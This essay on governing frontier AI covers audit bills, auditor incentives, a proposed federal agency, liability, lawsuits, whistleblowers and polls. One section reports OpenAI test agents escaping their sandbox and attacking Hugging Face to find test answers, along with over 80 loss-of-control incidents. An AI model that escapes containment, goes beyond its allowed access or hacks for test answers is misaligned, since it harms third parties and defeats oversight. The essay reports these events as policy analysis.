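| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results |
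| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or carrying out audits |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license AI auditors and recommend a law |

California's SB 813 changed a good deal in the legislature. In the version Thomas described in April, a state commission would have licensed the auditors, and AI companies that volunteered for verification would have received some protection from lawsuits. This protection encourages companies to take part, but it can leave a victim without compensation if the auditor made a mistake. It also makes lenient auditors more attractive to companies, which get the same protection with less effort.

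Illinois makes the audit compulsory, so it doesn't depend on companies volunteering. But an audit can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. The Transparency Coalition says that auditors will verify whether a company follows its safety protocols and the law, and that the only widely recognised American framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its protocols even if those protocols were weak.

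The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act would introduce audits nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), duties would depend on a developer's size and would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

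OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but says it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Auditors usually arrive months later, so if nobody wrote down why a company dismissed a worrying test result, they have to rely on people's memories, which self-interest may distort.

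The sponsors also want national standards to prevent a patchwork of state laws. If the final text overrode the Illinois law, the federal audit would need to be at least as strict. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate to let states add to whatever Congress requires.

### When auditors compete to be lenient

An auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems, as the credit-rating agencies did before 2008. The Transparency Coalition answers that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite having a reputation to protect. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for non-audit services.

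A simple calculation shows when leniency pays. Let V be what a client is worth to the auditor, s the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report, d the chance that somebody discovers a false one, and P the cost to the auditor if they do. Honesty is the more profitable choice when

d × P > s × V

Suppose an auditor expects $50 million in future fees from a frontier AI company, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $20 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to outweigh that cost, which is more than a small auditing firm could pay. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough.

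A private auditor of frontier AI would depend unusually heavily on each client. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but there are only about five frontier laboratories, so an AI auditor that lost one contract might lose a fifth or more of its business.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how to fix these incentives. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80%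 less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change helped. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than the dangers of an AI model. Still, none of the reforms requires a theory of deep learning. A state could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and stop companies from dismissing them early. It could also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, as Congress largely did for accountants after Enron.

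Even honest auditors need good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. It also says that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If many tests are defensible, a lenient auditor can choose the easiest one without lying.

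### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They say that Congress has built up a "regulatory debt" in technology policy by relying on laws written for other purposes, and they cite the use of export controls against Anthropic in June as one example. They compare this to "technical debt", the problems that accumulate when engineers keep patching software instead of rebuilding it.

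The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would require safety testing and transparency, but it would also promote competition, protect data and prepare for future technologies. AI companies train models on personal data, rent computing power from a few cloud providers and reach the public through search engines and app stores. Congress never passed suitable rules for most of these markets, so Ramzanali and Lenhart think a law covering only a few frontier companies would miss many of the problems.

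A public agency has several advantages as a tester. AI companies cannot fire it, the law can guarantee its access to their models, and it can combine what it learns from all the companies. It can also use classified information, and it can order a model off the market without raising concerns about giving that power to a private body.

The proposed agency's broad remit is a weakness, however. Congress has argued about privacy and competition for years without passing comprehensive laws on either, and those disputes could delay safety testing. Thomas thinks a new agency would be harder to get through Congress than the alternatives and could take years to set up. It would also need to compete for staff, and he puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. A director responsible for both competition and safety might also neglect one of them.

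Thomas acknowledges that Congress could in theory give an agency the advantages of an industry body, including higher pay, industry fees and faster rule-making, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all of them. It has granted some separately: the FDA collects fees from drug companies, and the SEC can pay its staff more than most of the civil service.

Political interference is harder to fix. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who got the job, resigned in July after about three months. A new agency could face the same interference.

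The three institutions can share the work, so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. A public agency could set the pass mark, keep the power to stop a release and assign private auditors, who would be paid from a compulsory charge on the industry. It could also repeat some of their tests. If five laboratories each submitted one new model version a month, the auditors would carry out 60 evaluations a year, and an agency that repeated one in ten would need to run only six. If an auditor gave a false pass in five evaluations, the agency would have about a 41% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

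A body about the size of Britain's AI Security Institute could manage that task. But the agency would need experts who can tell whether an auditor missed a problem through leniency or bad luck, and a president could still press its director to ignore their findings.

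## How can the public hold AI companies and regulators to account?

Whether a model helps people break into computer networks is a technical question that a good tester can answer. How much of that danger to accept in return for the model's benefits, and who should bear it, depends on people's values. Most decisions about frontier AI involve both, so leaving them entirely to experts gives experts a choice that belongs to the public.

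### Why experts can't say how much risk is acceptable

Imagine a model that speeds up medical research and saves 200 lives a year. Experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. On average, that is 100 deaths a year:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100

A person who counts only average deaths would release the model. Another person could accept the same estimates and still refuse, because a million deaths at once might wreck a society, or because the victims never agreed to the risk and may not be the patients who benefit. Virologists and engineers can improve the estimates, but they can't determine from their training which person is right.

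Technical work also involves value judgments. If a law requires 99% confidence in a test result instead of 95%, examiners need about 50% more trials, and somebody has to decide whether the extra certainty is worth the delay.

The opposing worry is that the public gets the facts wrong. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Slovic found that the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year, while other people also considered dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Much of the disagreement was therefore about values. But the League's members seem to have simply underestimated the danger of X-rays, which they ranked 22nd and the experts ranked seventh.

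### What negligence and strict liability require

A court can hold a company responsible without the legislature having written a rule for its technology. Under the law of negligence, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

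where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss. If a company could have isolated its test network for $2 million, and skipping this created a 10% chance of $50 million in damage, the expected loss was $5 million and the company should have paid for the isolation.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products. The court doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. The company, which knows its own technology best, has a reason to look for safeguards officials haven't thought of.

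Both kinds of liability require less advance knowledge than detailed rules do. A regulator writing a rule for AI tests would have to foresee how models might escape, while a judge has to understand one escape that has already happened and can draw on documents, witnesses and experts from both sides.

Judges and juries still make mistakes. In the 1980s some juries awarded damages against the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, although large studies had not shown that it caused birth defects. The maker had already withdrawn the drug in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and the Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. In a 1993 case about Bendectin, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from juries.

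Hindsight causes another kind of error. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told a second group that the flood had happened, and 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

Proving causation can also be hard. When government auditors got attack plans from chatbots in 2026, none of the information was new. A company whose chatbot had helped a real attacker could argue that the attacker would have managed without it.

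### Harms too large to pay for

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million a year to eliminate the risk, even though doing so would be worth $1 billion a year to the public. Thomas makes this argument against relying on lawsuits for catastrophic risk.

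Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Kornbluh. If one of its models caused a catastrophe, compensation could not undo any deaths, and the company might still be unable to pay for the damage, because its valuation depends on future sales, most of which would disappear.

Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents, because insurers would charge careless companies more. But the cover insurers offer is limited. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides a further layer above that. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

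Another idea is to make companies pay heavy damages for near misses, while they still have the money. Thomas objects that a legislature or the courts would first have to define a near miss, and that both are slow. The bills before Congress combine liability with rules. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, Kornbluh reports, and Senator Kelly's plan would hold companies liable if they knowingly hide serious risks. Kornbluh adds that a court could treat a breach of the safety rules as evidence of negligence, so the jury wouldn't have to work out for itself what reasonable care means.

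### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to KQED, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

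About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later.

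State officials reacted quickly after OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. By August 3, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general had demanded an explanation and told OpenAI to keep all its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California issued its own on September 30 and sued on November 16.

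### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on two general laws rather than SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke this law by promising the public secure test environments and constant monitoring that the company did not provide. The other law, which dates from 1872, lets officials stop a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. He also argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer on the internet.

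To prove either claim, the state has to show what OpenAI knew, what it promised and what it did. It doesn't need to explain how the models think. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Those signs are the best answer to the objection that the state is judging OpenAI in hindsight, because if OpenAI's own logs showed escapes in June, a judge doesn't need to guess what a careful company would have expected in July.

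Scherer worried in 2016 that someone harmed by an autonomous system might have nobody to sue. Bonta's answer was "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The state also alleges a pattern, citing OpenAI's statement to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that in one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

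In its defence, OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has also said it is building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access.

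OpenAI may not gain much by arguing that other laboratories have the same problem. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand heard a case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs had them. Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness, since California has sued only one company.

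The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts held three companies liable under nuisance law for promoting lead paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could cite that decision, although Bonta's claim concerns OpenAI's own experiments, not something it sold.

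The fines may be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count the violations differently. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual communications as violations, and the penalty came to $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

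A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than any money it had to pay. To write one, the judge would have to decide how isolated a test environment must be, the kind of technical question that lawsuits were supposed to avoid. Judges usually handle this by appointing an outside monitor. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so California's allegations remained unproven.

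### Other attorneys general and private citizens

State attorneys general have some advantages over a new agency. They already exist, they can demand documents, and voters elect most of them. In October 2026 eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits contained long identical passages because the states had coordinated and hired the same lawyers. Sharing lawyers lets states share expertise at low cost. But many attorneys general run for higher office, which gives them reasons to prefer famous defendants.

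Congress could also let ordinary people enforce AI rules. American environmental laws allow citizens to sue a factory that exceeds the limits in its permit. These suits are fairly simple to bring because the limits are numerical and the factory has to report its own discharges. AI law has no such limits yet, so a citizen suit against a frontier developer would turn into an argument about what "safe" means.

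On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. The groups want to stop the companies from developing advanced AI systems, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). They are not seeking money.

The nonprofits use the complexity argument against the industry, saying that companies that don't fully understand their own models can't protect the public from them. This is a reasonable inference from what the companies' leaders have said, but I doubt that a trial court is the right place to act on it. While Bonta is asking a judge to decide whether one company broke its promises, the nonprofits' case depends on whether the benefits of frontier AI justify its risks, which is a choice for voters and legislators. The court may not reach that question, because private plaintiffs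 under this law must show that they lost money or property.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know about a danger long before prosecutors do. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

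OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the violations.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also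 warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Both could be partly true. A company that tests hacking tools needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher can break such a rule while trying to tell an investigator everything relevant.

The case does show a gap in the law. California's protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Legislators could extend it to cover reports to approved evaluators. A company could still punish careless leaks, but it would have to prove its reasons in court instead of stating them in a post on X.

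### Publishing test results

The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a reason not to let companies choose which results the public sees. Since the late 1970s, the US highway safety agency has crash-tested new cars and published the scores, so buyers can compare cars without understanding the engineering. AI test scores are less reliable than crash-test scores, but publishing them would still let outside researchers look for errors, compare companies and notice when a company had stopped reporting a test.

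Published results also become evidence in court, because a company that has reported a weakness can't later claim it was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason not to look for weaknesses. A law requiring them to run certain tests and publish the results would remove the option of not looking. Testers can leave out working attack methods and still report how often the attacks succeeded.

### What the polls say

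Thomas writes that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The figure matches one from a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. The Pew Research Center and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, have asked related questions, as have Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute jointly.

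| Pollster | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed |
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
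| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK adults, late 2024 | Whether it matters that government or regulators, not just companies, can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product | 88% said it was important |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

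All four surveys are more than a year old and predate the events of summer 2026. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking about the security of their bank details. It asked about slower development without saying how much slower or what people would lose. The result is good evidence that most Americans don't want speed put ahead of everything else, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a six-month delay to a useful medical model.

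Polls suggest that the public doesn't want far more AI regulation than experts do. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and 56% worried that government would not go far enough, almost the same share as the public. The two groups disagreed much more about AI's benefits. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run the safety tests, so most people seem content to leave technical questions to specialists.

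### What citizens' assemblies have decided

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and argue before they decide. This answers the main objection to polls, that respondents may never have thought about the subject.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, worked with researchers in Manchester on two citizens' juries of 18 people each. The jurors had to choose between a more accurate AI system and a less accurate one that could explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they mostly preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations, because a rejected applicant or a defendant needs reasons they can challenge. The regulator drew on these findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

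The jurors didn't need to know how a neural network works. Experts told them what each system could do, and the jurors decided what mattered more in each setting. Their answers were more precise than a general demand for explainable AI.

A Belgian panel had less effect. In early 2024, while Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. They wanted the technology to serve people and stay under human control. But negotiators had already agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's advice came too late to change it.

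A citizens' assembly has influence only if someone with power has agreed to respond. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly that recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion. The government held a referendum on the change in 2018, and 66% of voters approved it. A legislature could similarly ask an assembly how much risk from a frontier model is tolerable, and promise to vote on the answer before regulators set a pass mark. The organisers would have to choose the expert witnesses carefully, since a biased panel could lead the members to almost any conclusion.

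### How to check a regulator that works in secret

Some findings about frontier models have to stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon would help people build one. But secrecy also hides laziness, favouritism and error, and voters can't judge a regulator if they don't know what it has decided. The US government has not even disclosed the framework under which it tests models.

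An agency could publish much of what the public needs without helping attackers, including its standards, how many models it tested, how long each test took, how often it demanded changes, and whether it ever overruled its own examiners. It could release fuller reports once developers had fixed the weaknesses its tests found.

When information must stay secret, people outside the agency who have security clearances can examine it on the public's behalf. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a small federal body called the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the classified evidence. In January 2014 it reported publicly, without revealing how the agency tracked anyone, that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to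 the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

Such a check can easily disappear. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do most of its work. GAO, which ran the chatbot tests, is harder to disable, because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. Congress could order the testing centre to open its files to GAO auditors with security clearances and require GAO to publish a summary every year.
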